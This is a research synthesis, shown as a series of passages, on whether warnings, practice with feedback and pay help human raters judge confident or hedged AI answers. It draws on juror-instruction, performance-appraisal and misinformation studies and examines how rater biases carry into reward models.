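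Experts in training may respond no better to a general warning. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026), a review of how people handle false AI output, describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT for diagnosis. Warning the students that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how readily they took its advice. They may have seen that warning so often that they learned nothing new from it.

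Blanchard and colleagues find that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects across the studies they review. More specific information looks better. They cite experiments by Cabrera and colleagues in three domains, where descriptions of where an AI system tended to fail helped people detect errors and rely on the system more appropriately. A developer could tell raters, for instance, that the current model often cites real papers for claims that don't appear in them. But the evidence for such descriptions is still limited, and they would need updating whenever the model's typical errors changed.

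Blanchard and colleagues also distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, checking it, and relying on it, which many studies merge. Most experiments record only reliance, so if a warning fails, researchers cannot tell whether people ignored it, became suspicious but didn't check, or checked and missed the error. Each failure needs a different remedy, so a rater trial should record which sources raters open and which calculations they repeat, as well as their verdicts.

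*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026), one of the newest tests, used a general warning that language models "can sound confident and persuasive, but their responses aren't always accurate or balanced" and that someone can instruct a model to manipulate people. A more specific version also disclosed that the AI in this case had instructions to persuade the reader to agree, or to disagree, with a particular question.

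As in McGuire's experiments, a person can resist persuasion without judging accurately. The specific warning would also be hard to adapt for raters, because it told readers which way the AI's text was meant to sway them. A developer would have to know which answers were wrong to give that warning, and would then hardly need raters to judge them.

No published experiment appears to have inoculated raters whose judgements then trained a model, and none of the 18 studies in Blanchard and colleagues' table did. The closest evidence comes from people who rated or used AI answers for the length of a survey, mostly without training or supervision. Paid raters work for longer, often with detailed guidelines and accuracy checks, so they may already be more careful than these participants. If so, a general notice might help them less.

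### Instructions to jurors

Psychologists have studied warnings about confident witnesses for much longer than warnings about AI answers. They use "sensitivity" to mean telling strong eyewitness evidence from weak, and "scepticism" to mean a general bias towards doubting eyewitness evidence.

The Telfaire instruction, the most widely used American jury instruction on eyewitness testimony, gives jurors five factors to consider when judging an eyewitness's accuracy. *An Examination of the Causes and Solutions to Eyewitness Error* traces it to a federal appeals court in Washington and concludes that the limited research on jury instructions shows no protection against eyewitness error.

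In 2012 New Jersey introduced a much fuller instruction, often called the Henderson instruction after the case that led to it. It explains that memory does not work like a video recording, describes the effects of stress, distance and poor lighting, and lists faults in how police run identity parades. It also tells jurors that a witness's confidence alone may not indicate reliability. Psychologists and campaigners against wrongful convictions welcomed it.

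Papailiou, Yokum and Robertson (2015), in *The Novel New Jersey Eyewitness Instruction Induces Skepticism but Not Sensitivity*, tested the New Jersey instruction on 335 people recruited online. Each watched a 30- to 40-minute video of a mock murder trial that depended on one eyewitness. In the version with a strong identification, the officer who showed the witness eight photographs did not know which one showed the suspect. In the weak version, the officer knew, asked leading questions and used only five photographs. The judge read either the New Jersey instruction or a sparse one based on Florida's.

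The table compares their results with those of two earlier experiments they describe, Greene's on the Telfaire instruction and Pawlenko and colleagues' on a set of teaching slides. The figures are the shares of mock jurors who voted to convict.

| Experiment and instruction | Strong identification | Weak identification |
|---|---|---|
| Greene, no Telfaire instruction | 41% | 3% |
| Greene, Telfaire instruction | 7% | 3% |
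| Papailiou, Florida-style instruction | 26% | 23% |
| Papailiou, New Jersey instruction | 12% | 9% |
| Pawlenko, standard instructions | about 30% | about 30% |
| Pawlenko, teaching slides | 55% | 16% |

The New Jersey instruction roughly halved convictions whether the identification was strong or weak. With either instruction, jurors' votes barely depended on the quality of the identification. Yet jurors rated their understanding of the judge at about 5.5 out of 6 on average. People rating AI answers who say a warning is clear may likewise be unable to apply it.

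This experiment gives good evidence of scepticism but weaker evidence that sensitivity did not improve. If a conviction after a strong identification counts as a hit and one after a weak identification counts as a false approval, d′ is 0.10 with the Florida-style instruction and 0.17 with New Jersey's. With about 80 people in each of the four groups, the 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly −0.6 to 0.7, so the experiment could have missed a worthwhile improvement.

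In Greene's study, the Telfaire instruction may have only made jurors more reluctant to convict. Jurors who received it appeared unable to tell the two cases apart, but only 3% convicted on the weak identification even without it, so that figure could hardly fall. Papailiou and colleagues also cite an experiment by Cutler, Dexter and Penrod in which the instruction increased neither scepticism nor sensitivity.

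Pawlenko's slides worked better than the New Jersey instruction. The 24 slides explained which factors make an identification reliable, and 293 students then read a written account of a murder trial. Convictions fell when the identification was weak and rose when it was strong, so the slides did not simply make the students more sceptical. But the students may have learned to look for exactly what the researchers had varied, because the slides covered the same kinds of factor. The New Jersey instruction also covered a relevant factor, since it recommended at least six photographs and the weak case used five. It still did not help, so covering the right factors is not enough to make an instruction work.

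Papailiou and colleagues offer several possible reasons. The New Jersey instruction took about 15 minutes to read, compared with five for the other one, and its length alone may have made mistaken identifications seem more likely. Jurors may also have taken the judge's long warning as a hint that this witness was unreliable. Pawlenko's students saw the slides before the trial materials and had no reason to think the slides came from a judge. Raters could take a notice from the company that pays them as a similar hint about the next batch of answers. One way to weaken the hint would be to present the warning as standing training that isn't tied to a particular batch.

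### A test with known answers

The crime in those experiments was fictional, so nobody could say whether an identification was correct. Helm and Chen (2025), in *Social Metamemory Judgments in the Legal Context*, used identifications whose accuracy they knew, so their study is the juror experiment closest to a rater's work. Witnesses watched a video of someone stealing a laptop, picked a person from a line-up and answered questions about their choice on camera. A further 487 US adults then each watched four of these recordings, two with a correct identification and two with a false one, and judged whether each witness was right.

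Before watching, one group read a traditional warning that included the sentence "A witness who is convincing may be wrong." A second group read that witnesses are accurate about 65% of the time when their confidence is low, 75% when it is moderate and 95% when it is high. A third group received no instruction.

Overall, participants believed 78% of the correct identifications and 37% of the false ones. Neither instruction significantly changed either figure, but the pattern across the three groups differed significantly between correct and false identifications (p = 0.035). With the traditional warning, people seemed to judge false identifications slightly better and correct ones slightly worse, which is consistent with greater scepticism. The accuracy rates did not change how people used a witness's confidence.

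Distrusting confidence would have been a mistake here. Witnesses who were right reported an average confidence of 84 out of 100 in one set of recordings and 77 in the other. Those who were wrong averaged 58 and 53. Helm and Chen also cite research finding that confidence is a fairly good sign of accuracy when police run the line-up well. But the New Jersey instruction calls confidence "generally an unreliable indicator of accuracy".

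Participants' written reasons give a better idea of what a useful instruction might contain. Those who judged three or four recordings correctly referred more to what witnesses said about their view of the thief, their attention and the difficulty of the choice. Those who judged two or fewer correctly relied more on how much detail a witness gave and whether the witness hesitated. Raters' preference for detailed AI answers resembles this reliance on detail. But the analysis shows only an association, so telling people to judge as the more accurate group did might not improve their accuracy.

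Helm and Chen note that the instructions that increased sensitivity in earlier experiments all educated or trained jurors instead of giving them a general warning. They tried to give people something more usable in a few sentences by telling them accuracy rates, and they suggest that more detailed training might have worked better.

### How far the juror findings apply to raters

Jurors and raters both have to decide whether to believe an account that may be sincere, detailed and wrong. They usually can't check the truth directly, and both receive instructions from an authority whose reasons they may try to guess. The juror experiments therefore give good reason to expect that a stern general warning could make raters reject more answers without judging them more accurately.

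The comparison with jurors is weaker when raters can check the AI's answer. Jurors cannot look up what a witness saw, so mock jurors who became suspicious could do little except discount the testimony, much like Bo's participants looking at the jars.

A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, and the law treats convicting an innocent person as worse than acquitting a guilty one. Papailiou and colleagues suggest that the New Jersey instruction may therefore be an improvement, even without better sensitivity. A developer may not want raters to accept fewer wrong answers if they also reject more correct ones, since those rejections enter the training data too. The tasks also differ, because mock jurors voted on guilt, which depends on all the evidence and on how they understood reasonable doubt, while a rater judges the answer itself.

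A witness reports how sure they feel, which can indicate how accurate their memory is, whereas a model's confident wording partly reflects which answers raters preferred in the past. Studies of witnesses therefore cannot show how well a model's confident wording predicts its accuracy.

A juror usually decides one case and may never learn whether the verdict was right, but a rater judges many answers. A developer can mix in test items and tell the rater which ones they got wrong. The juror experiments tested instructions without this feedback, so their poor results are weak evidence about how well a warning would work when followed by practice with feedback.

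## What practice, feedback and pay add to a warning

Since the 1950s, psychologists have tested ways of training managers to rate employees. They found that warning managers about common rating mistakes changes how they rate but doesn't reliably make them more accurate. Practice with feedback has worked better in the workplace, but experiments on news have had mixed results.

### Warning managers about rating errors

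The traditional method, rater error training, teaches people to avoid common faults in ratings. One is leniency, or giving everyone generous scores. Another is halo, where a general impression of an employee affects every score, so that someone good with customers also gets high marks for paperwork. Trainers explained these faults, often with charts of suspicious-looking ratings, and encouraged managers to lower their scores or spread them out.

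They assumed that ratings without these patterns would be more accurate. Pulakos (1983), in *A Comparison of Two Rater Training Programs*, explains why this may be wrong. Some employees really are good at everything, so uniformly high scores can be correct, and a manager who has learned to avoid them will misjudge those employees. She cites an estimate from four studies that ratings with more halo tended to be slightly more accurate, though the relationship was weak.

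Bernardin and Pence (1980) found that error training mainly got raters into the habit of giving lower ratings on average and spreading out the scores they gave each person. Their ratings did not become more accurate. In Borman's *Format and Training Effects on Rating Accuracy and Rater Errors* (1979), training also reduced halo without improving accuracy. The purpose of error training is usually obvious, so raters may just give the ratings they think the trainer wants.

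Pulakos compared error training with a second programme, which taught people what the rating scale meant and which behaviours to look for. She randomly assigned 108 people to one programme, the other, both or neither, and then had them rate videotaped performances whose true scores she had already established. Error training reduced halo but had no effect on accuracy. The second programme made ratings more accurate and less lenient. People who received both were less accurate than those who received only the second.

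Error training is itself a kind of warning, and it made good training less effective, which is a reason for caution about adding practice to a warning. Pulakos argues that error training leads people to monitor their own scores when they should be watching the employee. A notice about confident wording could similarly make raters think more about how many confident answers they have approved and less about whether the claims are true. A warning to check claims may avoid this problem, but a trial should include a group that practises without a warning.

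### Teaching a shared standard

Bernardin and Buckley proposed an alternative in 1981, called frame-of-reference training. According to *Beyond rating accuracy* (2024), they were responding to the inconsistent results of error training. Cotten (2004), in *An Examination of the Effects of Rater Training and Individual Prototypes*, describes its four steps:

1. Trainees receive a description of the job and discuss what it requires.
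2. They rate some practice examples and write down their reasons.
3. The trainer tells them how experts rated the same examples, and why.
4. The group discusses where its ratings differ from the experts'.

An error trainer might tell a manager that her scores are too high, while a frame-of-reference trainer might discuss the six out of seven she gave a sales assistant for handling a complaint. The experts gave him three because he never found out what the customer wanted. She now knows what to look for next time, and in other cases she will learn that her score was too low.

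Cotten describes an experiment by McIntyre and Smith (1984) in which frame-of-reference training produced more accurate ratings than error training or no training. Woehr and Huffcutt (1994) covered both methods in a meta-analysis, *Rater training for performance appraisal*. Roch, Woehr and colleagues (2012) updated it in *Rater training revisited* with over four times as many studies, and concluded that frame-of-reference training effectively improves accuracy.

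Practice itself seems to account for some of the benefit of rater training. McCusker and Hauenstein (2017), in *Rater training*, point out that earlier studies lacked rigorous control groups, which made it easier for any training to look effective. They compared the parts of the training with a better-designed control group and found that repeated practice ratings improved accuracy.

Accuracy in these studies usually means agreement with experts, but training can also teach people a wrong standard. Cotten taught students what makes a good professor, but deliberately described as effective some behaviours that students normally consider bad, and claimed that educational research supported her. The trained students changed their idea of a good professor more than untrained students did. If a developer's answer key contains mistakes, practice could teach those mistakes to every rater. Someone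 needs to check each practice answer independently, which is easier for a factual claim than for the quality of a professor.

### Feedback after an inoculation game

In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, Leder, Schellinger and colleagues (2024) added practice with feedback to Bad News and to a similar game, Harmony Square. In the first of six experiments, 191 people recruited online played Bad News and then rated 12 social media posts. Half of them also learned whether each post was real and which manipulation technique it used, if any. A week later, everyone rated a different set of posts, which they had seen once before the game. Those who had received feedback trusted false posts less (by 0.56 standard deviations) and real posts more (by 1.03) than those who had not.

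That large effect may come partly from bolder ratings, because the exercise praised people only for ratings near the ends of the seven-point scale. In the second experiment, with 312 people in the UK, Leder and colleagues tried three forms of feedback. Telling people whether a rating was right or wrong was clearly more effective against false posts than the game alone (0.35), as was also showing them the extreme rating as the ideal answer (0.71). The third form asked people to name the manipulation technique and had no clear additional effect on false posts. Leder and colleagues suggest that people may have concentrated on guessing the technique instead of judging the post.

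All three forms increased trust in real posts. The researchers then built short feedback exercises into the public versions of the games. Players judged four or five headlines, and those who called a real one misleading were told not to be too sceptical. The table shows the change in ratings from before to after the game, in standard deviations. The last column is the change in the gap between ratings of real and false items.

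| Game | People | Feedback | False items | Real items | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony Square | 257 | No | −0.46 | −0.32 | 0.02 |
| Harmony Square | 302 | Yes | −0.16 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Bad News, experiment 4 | 960 | No | −0.32 | −0.19 | 0.07 |
| Bad News, experiment 4 | 930 | Yes | −0.24 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Bad News, experiment 5 | 419 | Yes | −0.15 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Bad News, experiment 6 | 882 | Yes | −0.12 | 0.25 | 0.33 |

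Without feedback, players became more suspicious of both real and false items. With feedback, they trusted real items more than before, and their ratings of false items fell less than after the game alone. The improvement therefore came mainly from recognising real news.

The improvements are smaller when measured with ROC curves. Leder and colleagues report that the area under the curve rose by 0.39 standard deviations with feedback in Harmony Square, but by only 0.06, 0.06 and 0.19 in the three Bad News experiments. The increase in the second Bad News experiment was not statistically significant.

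The ROC analysis covers only the last four experiments, which, unlike the first two, did not assign people at random. The groups with and without feedback played in different weeks, so they may have differed in other ways. None of the six experiments tested feedback without a game, so they cannot show whether raters who get feedback would also need the inoculation.

### When practice did not help

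In *Effects of Inductive Learning and Gamification on News Veracity Discernment*, Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke (2023) tested practice alone. They used inductive learning, in which people sort examples into categories and work out the differences for themselves. This method has helped people learn to distinguish bird species and the work of different painters. One group judged 42 headlines, half of them true, and learned after each one whether they were right. A second group did the same exercise with game features such as badges and a progress bar, a third played the game Bad News, and a fourth had no training. All 282 participants, who lived in the US, then rated 36 new headlines.

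| Group | People | Area under the ROC curve |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 72 | 0.79 |
| Practice with feedback | 70 | 0.79 |
| Practice with feedback and game features | 70 | 0.81 |
| Bad News | 70 | 0.79 |

The differences were not significant, and in a Bayesian analysis the results were about 38 times more likely if the groups did not differ than if they did. A modest benefit is still possible, because the published figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.07 for the gain from the game-like practice. The raters who judged better in the earlier worked example gained 0.10, which is above that range.

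Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues suggest that the training was too short. Participants saw 21 headlines of each kind once, whereas a successful study of shapes showed 32 examples of each kind twice. The content of the feedback may matter more, because participants learned that a headline was false but not how they could have known. Learning that Nancy Pelosi's son was not arrested for murder doesn't help a reader judge whether Donald Trump donated a million dollars after a hurricane. False headlines may have little in common apart from being false, unlike birds of one species, which share visible features.

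The practice headlines also named their sources, but the test headlines did not, so anyone who had learned to rely on the source could not do so in the test. In Leder's experiments, by contrast, the feedback often explained what was misleading, and many of the false test items used techniques from the game. Practice probably works best when it teaches a method that people can reuse on the test items. For raters, that method should be a way of checking answers, because wrong answers on different subjects may share no feature that raters could learn to spot.

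### Paying for correct verdicts

Raters may already know how to check an answer but not bother to do it. If so, pay could improve their judgement without training. In the network meta-analysis described earlier, financial incentives raised discrimination (d′) by about 0.2 and did not clearly change response bias.

Experiments with AI answers show that pay alone does not stop people from accepting wrong ones. Wen's evaluators and Bo's participants could earn more by being right, but in some conditions they still accepted more than half of the wrong answers. Neither experiment had an unpaid group, so neither shows whether pay changed discrimination or response bias.

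Paid raters may also have less to gain than survey participants, because many already work under accuracy checks. After an experiment on training people to rate performance, Heneman tentatively concluded that raters were already highly motivated to be accurate, and that more effort should go into improving their skill.

A badly designed bonus can reward raters for being distrustful or for approving everything. Suppose a batch has 100 test items, 80 with correct answers and 20 with wrong ones. The table shows the points that three bonus schemes would give to the raters from the earlier worked example and to raters who don't read the answers.

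| Rater | 1 point per wrong answer rejected | 1 point per right verdict | 4 points per wrong answer rejected, 1 per correct answer approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Rejects everything | 20 | 20 | 80 |
| Unwarned | 10 | 78 | 108 |
| More distrustful | 14 | 70 | 112 |
| Judges better | 14 | 82 | 124 |

If raters are paid only for catching errors, someone who rejects everything earns the most. If every right verdict pays the same and most answers are correct, a rater who approves everything earns more than an unwarned rater who reads the answers. The last scheme pays the same for approving everything as for rejecting everything, and the best judges earn clearly more. It still pays distrustful raters slightly more than unwarned ones, so a developer using it should keep measuring how many correct answers raters reject.

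### What to put in a practice set

The choice of practice answers creates a similar problem. To teach raters about persuasive wrong answers, a trainer may collect 20 good examples and ask raters to find the error in each. Every answer is then confident and wrong, so a rater who rejects them all is always right.

Adding correct answers solves the problem only if they sound as confident as the wrong ones. The next table compares three practice sets, on the assumption that raters who check answers approve 90% of the correct ones and reject 75% of the wrong ones.

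| Practice set | Reject everything | Reject every confident answer | Check the claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 confident wrong answers | 100% right | 100% right | 75% right |
| 10 confident wrong, 10 hedged correct | 50% | 100% | 82.5% |
| 10 confident wrong, 10 confident correct | 50% | 50% | 82.5% |

In the first two sets, raters learn from feedback that suspicion works better than checking. Checking gives the best score only in the third set. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues raise a similar objection to Bad News, which shows players examples of fake news but not of true news. They argue that people need to compare examples within each category and between the two.

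The practice set may not need equal numbers of right and wrong answers. The first exercise by Leder and colleagues had nine false posts and only three real ones, so a player who distrusted every post would have been right 75% of the time, yet feedback increased trust in real posts. Equal numbers are still safer for raters, because they remove any advantage from rejecting everything. The trainer should explain that half the practice answers are wrong by design and that ordinary work will have a different share. Otherwise raters may expect frequent errors in their job.

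### A training session for raters

A session could start with the warning and then use answers to 20 questions, in random order. The trainer would write a correct and a wrong answer to each question, with the same tone, length and number of citations, and show each rater one of them. One question might ask for the original price of a coat that costs $80 after a 20% discount. The wrong answer might be "The price was exactly $96, because adding 20% to $80 reverses the discount," and the correct answer might be "The price was exactly $100, because $80 is 80% of the original price."

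The rater gives a verdict before seeing any feedback, says how sure they are, and writes down which claim they checked. The trainer can use the written claim to tell whether a correct verdict came from checking or from a guess. Asking for the claim seems better than asking for the type of error, since naming the manipulation technique did not clearly help Leder's participants recognise false posts.

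The feedback then gives the right verdict and the evidence that decides it. In the coat example, 20% off $96 is $76.80, not $80, while 20% off $100 is $80. The rater could also see the other version of the answer at this point, with the differing step marked. Both versions are worded with equal confidence, so the comparison draws attention to the calculation.

Raters need as full an explanation when they reject a correct answer as when they miss an error. If a rater doubted the $100 answer because of the word "exactly", the trainer should say that the wording was no reason to reject it.

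Some practice items should involve cited sources. For example, an answer might cite a real study of adults as evidence about children, while the correct version would describe the same study accurately. With three minutes for each judgement and one for feedback, 20 items would take 80 minutes. Reading a warning takes far less time, so a developer needs to know whether practice adds enough to justify the extra time.

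To find out, the developer could randomly assign raters to four groups: warning only, practice only, both, or neither. Raters in the groups without practice should judge the same 20 answers without feedback, since rating the answers may help by itself. The final test should give no feedback and use new questions on new topics, with answers in the four combinations of wording and correctness described earlier. If raters improve on percentages but not on history, they have learned about percentages. The test also needs hedged answers, because ratings from a practice set of only confident answers don't reveal how raters treat hedged ones.

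### Errors that practice cannot fix

Some raters miss errors they could have found. They can do the arithmetic, for example, but accept a wrong answer because it looks complete. Practice should help these raters, because they need only a habit of checking and some idea of where to look.

Some raters don't know enough to recognise the error. A rater without medical training may be unable to tell whether a drug dose is safe for someone with kidney disease, even after finding the sentence that states it. An hour of practice won't teach them that. The developer should send such answers to a specialist, or let the rater mark them as "cannot tell" when the reference material doesn't settle the question.

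Lack of time and distraction can also limit how accurately people rate answers. A 5,000-token passage, like those in Wen's reading task, takes about a quarter of an hour to read at an ordinary pace, but the evaluators had three minutes. Practice might help them search the passage faster, but they still could not read all of it. In Cotten's experiment, people distracted by a second task gave less accurate ratings.

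A developer can find out why trained raters approved wrong answers by having them judge those answers again, first without a time limit. If they now find the error, they needed more time. If not, the trainer marks the sentence or step that contains the error, without saying what is wrong. Raters who then recognise the problem probably need more practice in choosing what to check, while those who still accept the answer probably lack the knowledge to judge it. The developer should put a few correct answers through the same procedure, with a sentence marked in each, so that raters can't assume a marked sentence is wrong.

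These causes limit what training can achieve. Suppose raters approve half of all wrong answers, and only half of the wrong answers contain errors they could find in the time available. If practice cuts approvals of the answers with findable errors from 50% to 20%, the overall false approval rate falls to 35%. If the overall rate falls much further, raters must also be rejecting more of the wrong answers whose errors they can't find. They can't tell these from correct answers of equal difficulty, so they will probably reject more correct answers too.

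## What warned judgements teach the reward model

Warning raters can change a trained model only by changing the judgements they record. Nobody appears to have trained a model on judgements from warned raters, but researchers have studied some of the steps between judgements and the trained model, and a simple formula helps to work out what could happen in the other steps.

### Weights for correctness and confidence

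The chance that a rater prefers the first of two answers can be written as

P = σ(a·Δq + b·Δs)

where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), the function used earlier to turn a gap between two scores into a probability. Δq is the difference in correctness. It is 1 if only the first answer is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 otherwise. Δs is the difference in confidence, scored in the same way. The weights a and b measure how much correctness and confident wording influence the rater. A positive b means that the rater favours confident wording, and a negative b means that the rater favours hedging.

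General distrust cancels out of this formula. If a warning makes every answer seem half a point less believable, the difference between the two scores stays the same, and so does the rater's choice. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about reward models. Comparisons cannot reveal a constant added to the scores of all answers to a question, and such a constant doesn't affect later training. Response bias, which matters so much when raters approve or reject single answers, is therefore harmless when they compare two.

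Distrust of confident wording is different. It cancels if both answers are equally confident, but if only one is, that answer loses more.

### A worked example

Suppose raters compare two answers to the question "What is the capital of Australia?" We call the pair misleading if the wording favours the wrong answer, as in "I think it may be Canberra" and "It is certainly Sydney." We call it helpful if the wording favours the correct answer, as in "It is certainly Canberra" and "I think it may be Sydney." The table shows how often the correct answer wins for several invented groups of raters.

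| Raters | a | b | Misleading pairs | Helpful pairs | Same wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favour confidence (unwarned) | 1.5 | 1 | 62% | 92% | 82% |
| Ignore confidence | 1.5 | 0 | 82% | 82% | 82% |
| Distrust confidence | 1.5 | −1 | 92% | 62% | 82% |
| Ignore confidence but judge correctness less well | 0.75 | 0 | 68% | 68% | 68% |
| Favour confidence but judge correctness better | 2.5 | 1 | 82% | 97% | 92% |

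Raters who distrust confidence score highest on misleading pairs, choosing the correct answer 92% of the time. But they lose as much accuracy on helpful pairs as they gain on misleading ones, so over equal numbers of both they are correct 77% of the time, the same as unwarned raters. A developer worried about persuasive wrong answers might miss this loss by testing a warning only on misleading pairs.

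The same test would also favour a warning that damaged raters' judgement. In the fourth row, the warning stops raters from favouring confidence but halves a, perhaps because they watch the tone and pay less attention to the claims. Their result on misleading pairs rises from 62% to 68%, while their results on all other pairs fall sharply.

Helpful pairs, in which only the wrong answer is hedged, are probably more common in ordinary work than misleading pairs, in which only the correct answer is hedged. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that language models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their correct ones. If the answers in a pair were hedged independently at these rates, only one answer would be hedged in about 30% of pairs with one correct and one wrong answer, and 72% of those pairs would be helpful. With that mix, raters who distrust confidence would choose correctly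 71% of the time, compared with 82% for those who ignore it and 84% for those who favour it.

Favouring confidence therefore helps slightly in this example, but it is still a poor thing to teach a reward model. The reward model would score wrong answers higher when they don't hedge, and training could remove the link between hedging and error that made confidence informative.

### How a model could learn to hedge

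If b is −1, a reward model that fits the raters' choices will score a hedged answer one point above the same answer stated confidently, even when it is correct. Training limits how far the model can move from its starting point. Lamparth and colleagues give the best result possible under that limit, in which the new probability of each answer is proportional to

old probability × e^(score/β)

A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting behaviour. Suppose a model hedges 10% of its correct answers and β is 0.5. The one-point advantage multiplies the odds of hedging by e², or about 7.4, so the model would then hedge 45% of its correct answers. If b were 1, it would hedge fewer than 2% of them. These figures are inferred from the formula, and nobody has tested them with warned raters.

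The closest precedent is InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences. OpenAI told its raters to reward "epistemic humility", or honesty about the limits of one's knowledge. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the finished model sometimes hedged on simple questions. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The researchers suspected that raters had rewarded hedging and that the reward model had learned to do the same, but they did not test this explanation.

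Hedging correct answers also harms users by making them less likely to accept those answers. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI system hedged when it estimated that its uncertainty was high. People's acceptance of the 13 correct turns that it hedged by mistake fell from 87% to 49%. When the researchers instead hedged only wrong turns, acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of correct turns did not change significantly. Thirteen turns are too few for a precise estimate, but the result suggests that a model that hedges everything would lead people to reject many correct answers.

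### What preference data and reward models favour now

The best-known evidence on hedging in preference data comes from Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*. They searched the datasets behind an open reward model for expressions of certainty and uncertainty. Expressions of uncertainty appeared in 5.02% of the texts raters rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Emphatic expressions of certainty were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%). Raters therefore seemed to dislike hedging rather than prefer emphatic certainty. But the comparison did not control for correctness, so raters may have rejected some hedged texts because the texts were wrong.

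The reward model trained on these datasets had much stronger preferences. Zhou and colleagues gave it questions about capital cities, each followed by only the opening words of a reply. Plain openings scored 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Under the usual formula for converting scores into choices, the gap between plain and hedged openings means the plain one would be chosen more than 99% of the time. A single scale from hedged to emphatic also seems too simple, because plain openings scored higher than either.

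In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of stated confidence directly. They attached a random high confidence score to one copy of an answer and a random low score to another. The reward models consistently favoured the copy with the high score, whether the answer was good or bad. Since the copies were otherwise identical, this is clear evidence of a positive b.

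Newer reward models still have this bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five, including the leader of a major reward-model benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". Adding this opening to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy at choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%.

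Human raters may be less biased by tone than the language models used in their place. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested language models that judged answers against a reference answer. A small model, Llama-3-8B, accepted 95% of GPT-4's correct answers in plain wording but only 48% after the researchers added hedges. The rate for a larger model, Llama-3-70B, fell only from 95% to 92%. Human judges in the same study based their verdicts on correctness. Judging is easier with a reference answer, so raters without one may rely more on tone.

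Reward models can also favour a style that people mildly dislike. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time, such as length, jargon or vagueness, and compared people's choices with those of reward models. On average, the features had a weak negative correlation with people's preferences (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with a strong reward model's preferences (0.36). For vague answers, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's more than half the time. Vagueness is not the same as hedging, since a vague answer can sound confident, but the finding means that developers cannot assume a reward model has the same biases as its raters.

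These results suggest that current reward models have a positive b, so a warning that lowers raters' b slightly could be useful. But a warning could also lower it too much, just as developers seem to have overcorrected for length. Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models, trained on data selected to remove a preference for long answers, penalise length. These models are less likely to choose a correct answer over a wrong one if the correct answer is long.

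### Estimating the weights

A developer can estimate a and b from choices between answers of known correctness. If m is the share of misleading pairs in which the correct answer wins, and h is the share of helpful pairs, then

a = ½[logit(h) + logit(m)]

b = ½[logit(h) − logit(m)]

where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)] reverses σ. Suppose unwarned raters choose correctly in 62% of misleading pairs and 92% of helpful ones, and warned raters in 75% of both. The unwarned raters have weights of about 1.5 and 1, while the warned raters have an a of 1.1 and a b of 0. The warning has stopped them from favouring confidence, but it has also made them worse at judging correctness.

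In a randomised trial, the developer can fit both groups together:

logit(P) = a·Δq + b·Δs + W·(a′·Δq + b′·Δs)

Here W is 1 for warned raters and 0 for the others, so a′ and b′ are the changes the warning causes. The order of the two answers should vary at random, and the analysis should allow for differences between raters and between questions. With 500 misleading and 500 helpful pairs in each group, the 95% interval for b′ in the worked example would extend about 0.25 either side of the estimate, or further once the analysis allows for those differences. That is precise enough to tell whether the fall is from 1 to 0 or from 1 to −1.

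The trial should also include pairs in which both answers are correct or both are wrong, because a single b cannot describe the ideal reward model. Fein and colleagues argue that a confident correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct one, a hedged wrong one and a confident wrong one. Confidence should therefore raise a correct answer's score and lower a wrong one's. Suppose these four answers score 1.5, 1, 0 and −0.5. The correct answer would win 82% of both misleading and helpful pairs, just as it does with raters who ignore confidence. The difference shows most directly when both answers are correct, where the confident one would win 62% of the time, or both are wrong, where the hedged one would win equally often. Raters who ignore confidence would split evenly in both cases. The difference also shows when a correct and a wrong answer are both confident or both hedged,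 since the correct one would win 88% of the time in the first case but 73% in the second. Raters who can't tell which answers are correct cannot apply this ideal, so for them a b near 0 is a more realistic aim.

Each answer should come in plain, emphatic and hedged versions, since plain and emphatic wording can have different effects. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* paired correct answers with wrong ones in all nine combinations of these wordings, and its design would suit part of the trial.

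The weights are harder to estimate from ordinary preference data. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) estimated the influence of 24 features on 15,000 choices, using a language model to decide which answers had each feature. Two of the features, explicit and implicit agreement with the user, were so strongly correlated that their separate estimates may be unreliable. Confidence, length and citations could cause the same problem if they often occur together. If the developer doesn't know which answers are correct, b will also include some of the effect of correctness, because models hedge more when they are wrong.

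### If b turns negative

If warned raters have a clearly negative b, the developer should keep their judgements out of training until it has a remedy. It should first change the warning, for instance by adding examples of confident correct answers. Raters can then judge the affected pairs again.

If that would cost too much, the developer can try to repair the reward model. Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models on extra pairs in which the answer with the exaggerated feature always lost. The models' disagreement with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with little change in performance on a general benchmark. To bring a negative b back towards 0, the extra pairs would contain two versions of one answer, differing only in confidence, and each version would win in half of the pairs. No one has tested this with judgements from warned raters. Zhou and colleagues caution that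 swapping labels in preference data could introduce new biases.

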